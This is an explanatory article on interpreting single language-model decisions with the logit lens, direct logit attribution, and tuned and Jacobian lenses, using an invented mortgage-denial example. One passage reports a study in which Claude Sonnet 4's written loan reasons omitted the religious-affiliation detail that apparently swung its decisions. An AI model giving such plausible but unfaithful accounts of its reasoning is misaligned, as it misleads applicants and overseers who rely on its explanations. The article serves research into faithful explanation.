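# Explaining a single high-stakes model decision with the logit lens and token attribution

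## How a language model reaches a decision and what an explanation of it claims

Explaining a single decision of a language model means saying why the model gave one answer rather than another for a particular text. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers train it to continue text, but anyone can use it to make decisions by ending the text with a question and treating the next word as the answer. When the decision is to refuse a loan or classify a patient as non-urgent, someone may have to give reasons for it, sometimes because the law requires them.

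The logit lens turns the model's internal state at each layer into a provisional prediction, so an analyst can see at which layer the answer appears. Token attribution gives each input token a score for its contribution to the answer. Both help explain the same computation, but what each can show depends on which part of the computation it examines.

### A mortgage application

US mortgage underwriting is a realistic example. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) uses about two million applications from 2018 and lists three standard figures for judging an applicant: the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), the debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income) and the credit score. Lenders denied 6.5% of those applications on average. They must ask applicants about race and ethnicity, but the law forbids them to base the decision on either. An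 explanation of a denial therefore has to identify the factors that drove it and help rule out race and ethnicity as factors.

Suppose a lender gives a language model an application with a loan-to-value ratio of 91%, a debt-to-income ratio of 47%, a credit score of 668 and the applicant's name. An instruction to answer "approve" or "deny" follows, and the text ends with "Decision:". The applicant and all numbers in this example, here and in later sections, are invented.

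### From text to verdict

The model first splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up its input and output. The debt ratio, 47%, might become the tokens "47" and "%". The model then looks up a vector for each token, a long list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

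These vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token position. Every layer adds its output to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Layers pass information to one another by adding to the stream and reading from it, and the stream itself does no processing.

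Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. Each layer makes two additions to the vector x at a given position:

x_mid = x_old + Attention(x_old and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head makes a "query" from the vector at the current position and compares it with a "key" made from the vector at each position up to and including the current one. These comparisons give each position a weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then multiplies the vectors by a learned matrix, averages the results using the weights, and adds the average to the stream at the current position.

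The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector that is added back to the original. In the mortgage example, a head might carry the debt ratio from "47" to the final colon, and a feed-forward block there might respond to a high debt ratio combined with a middling credit score. This is only a guess about how some model could do it, and the tools are meant to find out what a particular model does.

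After the last layer a final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The model then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

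If "deny" has a logit of 14.2 and "approve" has a logit of 12.9, and the two together have 98% of the probability, then "deny" has a probability of 0.77 and "approve" has a probability of 0.21.

The verdict comes from the vector at the last token position, the colon after "Decision", so an analyst who wants to see the verdict form has to look there. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* explains that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the whole input. The vector at "47" contains nothing about a credit score that appears later, and it is used to predict the token after "47", probably a percent sign.

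Because layers only add, the final logit of a token is a sum of terms from the embedding, each attention block and each feed-forward block. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this sum to measure how much each block raised or lowered a given token's logit. Normalisation complicates the split because it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector. Ferrando and colleagues note that normalisation becomes a linear operation (plus a constant) if that quantity is held fixed. With the divisor fixed at its actual value, the split is exact for this one application. It does not predict what would happen if a block's contribution were removed, because later blocks would then receive a different input.

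### Why "deny" and not "approve"

A logit of 14.2 means nothing by itself. Adding 100 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged. What carries information is the difference between two logits, and for a two-way decision the natural choice is the decision margin:

margin = logit("deny") − logit("approve") = 14.2 − 12.9 = 1.3

A positive margin favours denial. The margin also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, since the softmax subtracts the same term from both logits, which cancels. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this identity, which lets someone who sees only the output probabilities compute the margin. In the example, ln(0.77 / 0.21) gives the same 1.3. The margin corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, namely the unembedding column for "deny" minus the column for "approve". A layer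 pushes towards denial when the vector it adds points along that direction.

The contrast between "deny" and "approve" matters because much of the application raises the scores of both. The word "Decision", the colon and the instruction about the allowed answers all make both verdicts far more likely than an unrelated word like "banana". An attribution for "deny" alone may assign most of the credit to such tokens, which explains why the model produced a verdict but not why that verdict was "deny".

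*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows that token attribution can change depending on which alternative the prediction is compared with. GPT-2 continues the text "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard attribution usually gives the most credit to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which helps determine the grammatical form of the next word. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the credit went to "dog". When they compared "barking" with "walking", it went to "stop".

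They also ran a larger test on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, using pairs of sentences that differ by one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. For each pair, a rule identified the word that should determine the correct choice, such as the subject a verb must agree with. Contrastive attributions matched these words better overall, while ordinary attributions did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the identified word and the prediction. This is encouraging for a mortgage application, where the debt ratio may appear hundreds of tokens before the decision, though grammar is much simpler than credit risk.

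An explanation has to compare the decision with the right alternative. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* that an input feature can favour a decision over one alternative but not over another. If the lender also allowed "refer", which hands the case to a human underwriter, "why deny and not refer?" could have a different answer from "why deny and not approve?". Ferrando and colleagues point out that synonymous tokens compete for probability, so a model that spreads its refusals over "deny", "decline" and "reject" has no single logit for refusal. It helps to fix the wording of the answer in the instruction and then check that the two expected tokens take nearly all the probability, as they do in the example, where they take 98%.

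### Three claims that sound alike

Consider three sentences an analyst might write about the denial:

- Information about the applicant's ethnicity was present inside the model.
- The debt-to-income ratio raised the decision margin.
- What layer 18 wrote at the last position caused the denial.

Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and each calls for different evidence.

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a chosen piece of information is present in a model's internal vectors. To build one for ethnicity, the analyst runs the model on many applications for which the applicant's ethnicity is known, stores the residual-stream vectors from one layer, trains a classifier on them, and checks its accuracy on applications it has not seen. High accuracy would mean that the vectors carry information about ethnicity, perhaps because names correlate with it, but not that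 the model used this information to decide. Ferrando and colleagues stress this limit and add that the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading something the model had already computed. Researchers therefore compare a probe with one trained on randomised data.

Like a probe, the logit lens gives an observation of the model's internal state. It uses the unembedding matrix where a probe uses trained weights, and it shows which tokens a layer's vector would favour if the model stopped there. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, the opening unit of a course on model internals, warns that what such observations show could be a by-product with no role in the computation. If "deny" leads from layer 18 onwards, the reading establishes only that the vector at that layer already favours denial under the lens.

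An analyst can test whether the debt ratio affected the score by changing the ratio and running the model again. If lowering the ratio from 47% to 30% moves the margin from 1.3 to −0.6, the ratio affected the score enough to reverse the verdict. If deleting the applicant's name moves the margin from 1.3 to 1.1, the name also affected the score, but the application would still have failed without it. Attribution methods that remove or replace tokens measure such changes directly. Gradient-based methods only estimate them, using how fast the score changes under a tiny change in the input vectors. Neither kind of method shows how the model got from the debt ratio to the verdict.

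To support a claim about an internal step, the analyst has to intervene inside the model. In activation patching, the analyst replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run and measures the effect on the output. For example, the analyst could take the layer 18 vector at the last position from the run with the 30% ratio, insert it into the original run, and see whether the margin drops. Steering is similar but adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. Interventions provide the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but they have limits. Ferrando and colleagues report that later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, which can hide a step's normal role. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an experiment can identify a real causal path without finding the others that contributed. It is therefore easier to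 defend the claim that a step had an effect than the claim that it was the reason for the decision.

Access often settles which of these claims anyone can investigate.

| Tool | Access it needs | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Internal vectors, plus labelled examples | The information was present |
| Logit lens | Internal vectors, final normalisation, unembedding matrix | The vector already favoured certain tokens |
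| Gradient attribution | Weights and gradients | This part of the input changed the score (an estimate) |
| Attribution by removal | Output probabilities | This part of the input changed the score (measured on an altered input) |
| Activation patching, steering | Ability to overwrite internal vectors during a run | This internal step affected the decision |

A lender can use every row if it runs an open model on its own machines, but usually not if it rents a model through a provider's interface. Barez and colleagues note that black-box deployments often don't let users inspect or change internal vectors. If the interface returns probabilities, attribution by removal still works. If it returns only text, the lender can estimate the probabilities by sampling the verdict many times and counting the results, which costs more and adds some noise.

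### Faithful and plausible

Even with full access to the model, an explanation can persuade everyone who reads it and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge has no cause to doubt it. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes the same problem in lending, where reasons constructed after a refusal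 can differ from what the model computed.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. In one pair, the model rejected one version and approved the other. Its written reasons discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, calling it an insurmountable concern in the rejection and saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the approval. Either explanation would satisfy a loan officer, but neither mentions religious affiliation.

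One flipped pair is weak evidence, since almost any added sentence might change the decision in a close case. The stronger evidence is that more flips went in one direction than the other. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in its reasons in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. The effect is small, and the edited sentences may have differed in more than religion. But the test needed only the model's outputs, and reading the reasons, however carefully, would not have revealed the pattern.

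Asking people whether an explanation is good therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a language model tuned for mortgage approval. Underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model for clarity, risk relevance and trust, among other things. These qualities are worthwhile, but they all concern plausibility. Even the grammar test by Yin and Neubig partly measures plausibility, because it scores an attribution higher for picking the word that a human thinks should matter.

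An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights explained how the model reached its answer. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself, such as deleting the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes.

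They doubt that any explanation will pass such tests perfectly, since an explanation simplifies the computation and so loses part of it. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary between models, tasks and single inputs. A method that is usually faithful can still misdescribe why this applicant was refused, so the analyst has to test the explanation on this application.

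## Reading the prediction at each layer with the logit lens

A model normally applies its final normalisation and unembedding matrix only to the last layer's output vector. The logit lens also applies them to the output vectors of earlier layers. This requires no extra training or labelled examples, and a single run of the model supplies all the vectors.

### The procedure

For the mortgage application, the analyst does the following:

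1. Choose the position, which for the verdict is the final colon. In a chat model the last position may be a marker that opens the model's reply.
2. Run the model once and save the residual stream at that position as it enters the first layer and after each layer.
3. Apply the final normalisation to each saved vector and multiply by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score at every layer.
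4. For each layer, record the top few tokens, the rank of the token the model finally outputs, the decision margin, and the divergence from the final distribution.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, write the third step as

z_ℓ = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ) + b

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, Norm is the final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix (written here with one row per token instead of one column), and b is a constant that only some models have. The softmax of z_ℓ gives the layer's provisional probabilities, p_ℓ. The formula includes the normalisation because the unembedding matrix was trained on normalised vectors.

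The usual measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_ℓ = sum over tokens of p_final(token) × ln( p_final(token) / p_ℓ(token) )

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the layer gives little probability to tokens that the final output favours.

After the last layer, the lens has to reproduce the model's own output. If it doesn't, the code may be normalising twice, since some software returns the last vector already normalised.

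*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the logit lens as setting the updates from all later layers to zero. A reading after layer 18 is therefore what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. This gives poor readings on some models, a problem covered in the next section.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, after trying it on a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the test text. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top, and later layers refined the order. After "model with 175", for example, the lens gave "million" at first and ended on a comma, although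 the real text continues with "billion".

One case didn't fit this gradual picture. nostalgebraist gave the model a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" in one sentence and reached "when people say" again in the next. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. An addendum to the post reports that at the first "plasma" the token stayed unusually visible in the readings through the layers, perhaps so that later positions could copy it. In the mortgage application, "approve" and "deny" both appear in the instruction, and a model might copy its verdict from there at a late stage. A verdict that appears late in the readings could therefore still rest on information that was in the residual stream much earlier.

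The lens is not guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, undo the rotation at the end, and compute the same output. The lens would then return gibberish for the layers in between. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so directions keep their meaning unless something in training causes them to change. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty is 1 for one change of size 1, but only 0.5 in total for two changes of size 0.5, so training favours many small steps over one large one. nostalgebraist was not fully satisfied with this account, because it suggests that early readings should resemble the input, and they almost never did.

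Later work supports this outline and adds detail. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers promote common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. Models also identify the valid response options in earlier layers, and recall facts and reason in later ones. For the mortgage application, this suggests that both verdicts may rise in the ranking before one ranks clearly above the other.

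A loan decision is more like a multiple-choice question than free text. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tracked the scores of the answer letters A to D through the layers of four instruction-tuned models, using 100 questions from each of four test sets. For each model, they looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's final answer improved most. In Qwen3-4B, this was layer 25 of 36 on every test set. On CommonsenseQA, the highest-scoring letter under the lens was correct for 26% of questions before that layer, about the same as guessing, 87% right after it, and 86% at the final layer.

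Llama-3.1-8B changed less abruptly. Its decision layer was 18 of 32 on three of the sets. On one of these, QASC, accuracy rose from 28% to 59% at that layer and reached 74% by the last. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the letter Llama finally chose still had an average rank of 1.97 out of 4 at the decision layer. The term "hard decision" seems to fit Qwen but is too strong for Llama. All of these figures are also averages over many questions, so they give an analyst a rough idea of where to look but can't show at which layer the model settled on its decision for one particular application.

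### A denial in three layers

This example uses a toy model with three layers, no final normalisation, and a vocabulary of two tokens, "approve" and "deny". The first row below is the vector that enters layer 1.

| Read after | Approve | Deny | Margin | Probability of "deny" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
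| Layer 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Layer 3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0 |

The final scores are the earlier 12.9 and 14.2 with 12.4 subtracted from each, so the margin is still 1.3. "Approve" leads at first and increases its lead in layer 1. The answer turns at layer 2, the first layer after which the margin has its final sign and keeps it. The margin has to keep its sign because an answer can take the lead and lose it again. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the lens to models counting the letters in a word to track where the correct answer gets suppressed.

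The embedding at the last position encodes only the colon, so the first reading is the same for every application that ends this way. The lead for "approve" after layer 1 might reflect something favourable in the file, or just that "approve" is a more common word, so these readings don't establish that the model initially leaned towards approving this loan. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe earlier work that found models favour answer words that are frequent in their training data, and corrected for this using an input with no content, such as "N/A". The same correction should work at each layer. If a blank application also gives a margin of −0.6 after layer 1, then that reading contains no information about this applicant.

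### Crediting each layer with its share

The lens gives a running total, and subtracting each total from the next gives what each layer added. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. In the toy model the embedding gets −0.1, layer 1 gets −0.5, layer 2 gets 1.5 and layer 3 gets 0.4, and the sum is the final margin:

−0.1 − 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.3

Layer 2 earned its credit by raising "deny" by 1.2 and lowering "approve" by 0.3. In general, if w_deny and w_approve are the two tokens' rows in W_U, the credit of any component is

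credit = (w_deny − w_approve) · (the vector that the component added)

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents the method as an extension of the logit lens to single components, such as attention heads or individual neurons in a feed-forward block. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built an interface for such readings that applies the lens twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward block. In one of their examples, a small model fills in the final year of a war that began in 1732, and the feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32. On a mortgage application, this finer split could separate a head that brings in information from a feed-forward block that uses it to promote "deny".

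Direct logit attribution counts only the effect of a component's own output on the final scores, not its effect through later layers. Suppose a head in layer 1 carries the debt ratio to the last position, and layer 2 uses it to raise the score for "deny". The head may get no credit, or even negative credit. Layer 1's credit of −0.5 therefore doesn't imply that the denial would have been firmer without layer 1. The interventions in a later section test whether a layer helped cause the decision.

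### What the final normalisation does to the sum

Real models normalise before the unembedding, and this breaks the simple addition. A common form divides the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. (It also multiplies by learned weights, which the example leaves out.) Suppose the toy model's residual stream consists of just the two scores. After layer 3 the divisor is

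√((0.5² + 1.8²) / 2) = 1.32

and the final margin shrinks from 1.3 to 0.98. The earlier readings have their own divisors, so the four margins become −0.63, −1.03, 0.86 and 0.98. The turn still comes at layer 2, since dividing by a positive number can't change a sign. But the differences between these readings no longer equal the layers' separate contributions, because the divisor changes along with the vector.

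The standard fix, described earlier, is to divide every contribution by the divisor's final value. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also does this. Dividing each original credit by 1.32 gives −0.08, −0.38, 1.14 and 0.30, which sum to 0.98, as they should.

Such a credit can differ greatly from the effect of removing the layer. In the same example, without layer 3's addition, the vector would be (0.5, 1.4), the divisor would fall to 1.05, and the margin would be 0.86. The margin would drop by 0.13, less than half of the 0.30 credited to layer 3. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a zero-sum dynamic, in which a larger contribution from one component scales down all the others, and removing that contribution scales them back up.

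The error can be large in practice. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed each attention head's output from the final vector in GPT-2 Small, normalised again, and measured the change in the correct token's score. Across 1,000 passages, the credits computed with the fixed divisor differed from this change by 49% of its average size. When they fine-tuned the model to use a constant in place of the variable divisor, the error fell to zero, which shows that normalisation was the source. They measured the scores of single tokens, so the error for a margin between two tokens could be different.

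*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), an older study, gives more reason to trust the overall pattern. It compared lens-style credits for parts of GPT-2 with direct effects measured by intervention, and the two differed only in magnitude. An analyst can probably trust direct logit attribution to identify which layers contributed most to the denial, but shouldn't report the credits as exact percentages.

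The credits also depend on which formula the software uses, so it is worth checking. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that normalises each contribution separately, by its own size. On the toy numbers, layer 3 would then get 1.41 and layer 2 1.72, although layer 2 contributed almost four times as much to the margin. The credits would add up to 1.33 instead of 0.98. Separate normalisation removes most of the difference between large and small contributions, which is what the analyst wanted to measure.

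### From logits to probabilities

A reader of the explanation may want to know how much each layer added to the probability of denial. Credits in logits don't answer this, because the softmax is not linear. With two possible answers,

p("deny") = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

How much a layer's logit credit changes the probability of "deny" depends on the margin accumulated before that layer. If a layer adds 0.4 to a margin of 0, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the margin starts at 0.9, as in the toy model, adding 0.4 raises the probability from 0.71 to 0.79. If it starts at 4, the probability rises by less than one percentage point.

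Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, deals with this by crediting layers in probability from the outset. The method draws a straight line from each layer's vector to the next and adds up the change in the answer's probability along that line, with normalisation and softmax included. Mathematically this is the integral of a gradient along a path, and such an integral equals the difference between the values at the two ends:

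credit of layer ℓ = p_ℓ("deny") − p_(ℓ−1)("deny")

The credits sum to the final probability minus the starting one, because the intermediate terms cancel. In the toy model without normalisation, with the embedding as the starting point, the layers get credits of −0.12, 0.36 and 0.07. These sum to 0.31, the rise from 0.48 to 0.79. Nguyen starts from an average vector instead of the embedding.

The exact sum is less impressive than it sounds, because the integral reduces to a difference between endpoints, and anyone with the lens probabilities can get the same credits by subtraction. If the lens probabilities are wrong at a layer, the credits will be wrong too. The credits also depend on which layers the analyst includes, because a layer is credited with the change from any layers skipped just before it. Nguyen acknowledges that the method also leaves out whatever a layer contributes through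 the layers above it, and recommends component-based methods like direct logit attribution for measuring a layer's total effect. That advice seems wrong, since direct logit attribution leaves out the same indirect effects. Nguyen proposes testing whether disabling the layer where the probability arrives damages the prediction most, but reports no results yet.

### Choosing which tokens to read

The toy model had one token for each verdict, but real answers often take several. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and that the lens works best when the expected continuation is a single predictable token. A hospital's "non-urgent" will probably split as well. A common workaround is to read only the first meaningful token of the answer, as *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for open-ended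 answers. This works if the permitted answers begin with different tokens, but it can't separate "approve" from "approve with conditions".

Combining the pieces doesn't solve the problem. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that summing or averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" gives the same result for "black hole" and "hole black". The pieces also come from different positions and can emerge at different layers. When Nguyen asked a small Llama model for the capital of Vietnam, it wrote "Hanoi" as "H" and "anoi". The first piece gained most of its probability at layer 15 and the second at layer 16, so "Hanoi" didn't appear at any single layer.

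Using letters as answers avoids splitting an answer into several tokens. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ended their prompts with an opening bracket so that the next token would be the letter of an option. But the logit lens then tracks the letter, and the model may settle on an option before matching it to its label. When the labels were roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy on QASC at layer 25 was 57% rather than 70%, although its final accuracy was slightly higher. Some of the apparent lateness of a decision may therefore come from finding the right label. For a loan decision, single-token words such as "approve" and "deny" are preferable if the model's vocabulary has them.

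Synonyms can hide a turn. Suppose that at some layer "approve" has a score of 1.3, "deny" has 1.0 and "decline" has 0.9. "Approve" leads each of the others, but refusal as a whole is ahead. The score of a group of tokens is the logarithm of their summed exponentials:

ln(exp(1.0) + exp(0.9)) = 1.64

The margin for refusal is then 1.64 − 1.3 = 0.34. Variants with a capital letter or a leading space are often separate tokens too, and they belong in the group. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they counted only the standard labels and would have missed variants such as "b" or "second". The analyst should fix the list before looking at any layer, to avoid adding words until the turn appears where they expected it.

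The top token at each layer is the easiest display to read, but it doesn't show an answer climbing from rank 5,000 to rank 2. The answer's rank at each layer does. The top few tokens can also mislead when they seem meaningful. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy graduate students, one participant looked for gender stereotypes with a list of pairs ending in "actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B ranked "steward" highly, but the top token at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was rightly unsure what to conclude. A suggestive word in the middle layers of a loan decision would deserve the same caution, since it may not have influenced the decision. Lincroft and colleagues also point out that the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

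The margin compares only "approve" and "deny" and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so one of them leads at every layer, even where both rank below thousands of unrelated words. A margin of −0.6 means little if the two verdicts together have a millionth of the probability. It helps to record their combined probability next to the margin at each layer, and to give the margin's sign little weight until that probability is substantial. If the lender also allows "refer", the margin should compare "deny" with whichever of "approve" and "refer" scores higher at that layer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* defines the margin this way for answers with several rivals. The leading rival can change between layers, so the analyst should record which one was used.

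## Correcting the logit lens when it misreads a layer

The logit lens multiplies a middle layer's vector by the unembedding matrix, which was fitted during training to the last layer's output. The result is meaningful only if the same direction represents "deny" in both layers, and nostalgebraist's example of rotated vectors showed that this can fail. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) add in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix.

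### A denial in swapped coordinates

Take a toy model with two scores, "approve" first and "deny" second. After a middle layer the vector is (0.8, 0.2), so the logit lens reads "approve" ahead by 0.6. Now suppose the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. They can do this by addition alone:

(0.8, 0.2) + (−0.6, 0.6) = (0.2, 0.8)

The model answers "deny", which leads by 0.6. A corrected lens applies the swap before decoding, so it already shows "deny" ahead by 0.6 at the middle layer. An analyst using only the plain lens would report that the model favoured approval and switched to denial at the end.

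The logit lens has misread the middle layer if the later layers swap the coordinates for every input, because the swap is then only a change of notation and the middle layer already held the denial. If they swap them only when the debt ratio is high, the swap is part of the decision, and a lens that applied it early would hide the step the analyst is looking for. A good correction should therefore include what later layers do to every text but not what they do specifically to this application. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both estimate this general effect from many texts, but in different ways.

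The double normalisation mentioned earlier can also cause a strange reading. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) disclose in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that a previous version of their work had this bug. With the bug, the reconstructed output matched the model's real top token in only 16% to 88% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the fix. Checking that the lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer would catch the bug, so that check should come before any change of lens.

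### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* after finding that the logit lens failed on several models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. On the mortgage application, the same failure would make the top token a colon, the input token, in many layers.

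They suggest two causes. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, which the logit lens leaves out. The coordinates also drift with depth, often sharply at the final layer. The tuned lens has a correction for each:

tuned_ℓ(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ represents the average of what later layers add, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the output. Together they form an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and each layer has its own. In the toy model, A_ℓ would be the swap and b_ℓ would be zero.

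Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final prediction and the layer's reading over a large sample of text. Belrose and colleagues started each map at the identity, which is the plain logit lens, and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own output and not the correct answer, training doesn't reward the lens for facts the model never learned. These lenses predicted text much better than the logit lens. One trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat version of the same model, with little loss of performance, so a lender that fine-tunes an open model might be able to reuse a published lens.

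However, this training rewards accurate predictions of the model's final output, regardless of how the lens arrives at them. Suppose a middle layer represents only high debt, and later layers reliably turn that into "deny". A_ℓ can then learn to translate "high debt" as "deny", and the tuned lens will show "deny" at a layer where the model has not yet computed it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question with "Mars" as an intermediate step, the tuned lens read the answer, "red", from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its rankings. In the first third of the model, A_ℓ was almost the identity, so the lens's better predictions there came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. An early tuned reading of "deny" may therefore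 contain no information about the applicant.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions with the most influence on the tuned readings, and removing them from the model's residual stream had a disproportionate effect on the model's output. That is good evidence that the lens doesn't pick up irrelevant details, but it doesn't answer the objection. A direction that the lens wrongly labels "high debt" would pass this test too, because the denial does depend on that direction.

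### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens around the causal question of which words the model would become more likely to output if the vector at some layer changed slightly.

Start with a small change δ to the vector at layer ℓ and position t. It passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, also reaches later positions. If δ is small enough, its effect on the final vector at position t' is just a matrix multiplied by δ:

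change in h_final,t' ≈ (∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

This matrix is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector rises when one number in the layer's vector rises. The later layers of the toy model turn (a, d) into (d, a). Raising a has no effect on the first output and raises the second at a rate of 1, while raising d does the reverse. The Jacobian is therefore

J = [0 1; 1 0]

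where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying it by (0.8, 0.2) gives (0.2, 0.8), the corrected reading. The toy model is linear, so its Jacobian is the same for every input. A real model's Jacobian changes from text to text, and the lens uses an average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t, and positions t' ≥ t

lens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity, this is the logit lens.

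Averaging over texts separates what a vector means from how the model uses it in one place. Suppose that strengthening the "debt" direction raises the score of the word "debt" by 0.5 in every text. It also raises "deny" by 2, but only in loan applications, which are one text in a thousand. A Jacobian computed on the mortgage application alone would rank "deny" first. Averaged over all texts, the effects are 0.5 for "debt" and 0.002 for "deny", so the lens ranks "debt" first, which matches what the layer holds. By design, the average doesn't show how the model got from debt to a denial on this application.

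Later positions matter because a model often stores information well before using it. The vector at "47" may represent heavy debt, but the next token is a percent sign, and words about debt or denial can only come later. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, notes that versions of the lens limited to a single output position were only mildly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests. Most of the measured improvement comes from including later positions.

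The review also explains why a Jacobian should avoid the tuned lens's mistake. The tuned lens is fitted to the output, so it captures whatever usually follows from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change in the vector too small to trigger that further processing, so it mostly shows what is already there. This argument is plausible but unproven. In the example above, "deny" stays out of the reading only because the Jacobian is averaged over texts, and a corpus of only loan applications would let it back in.

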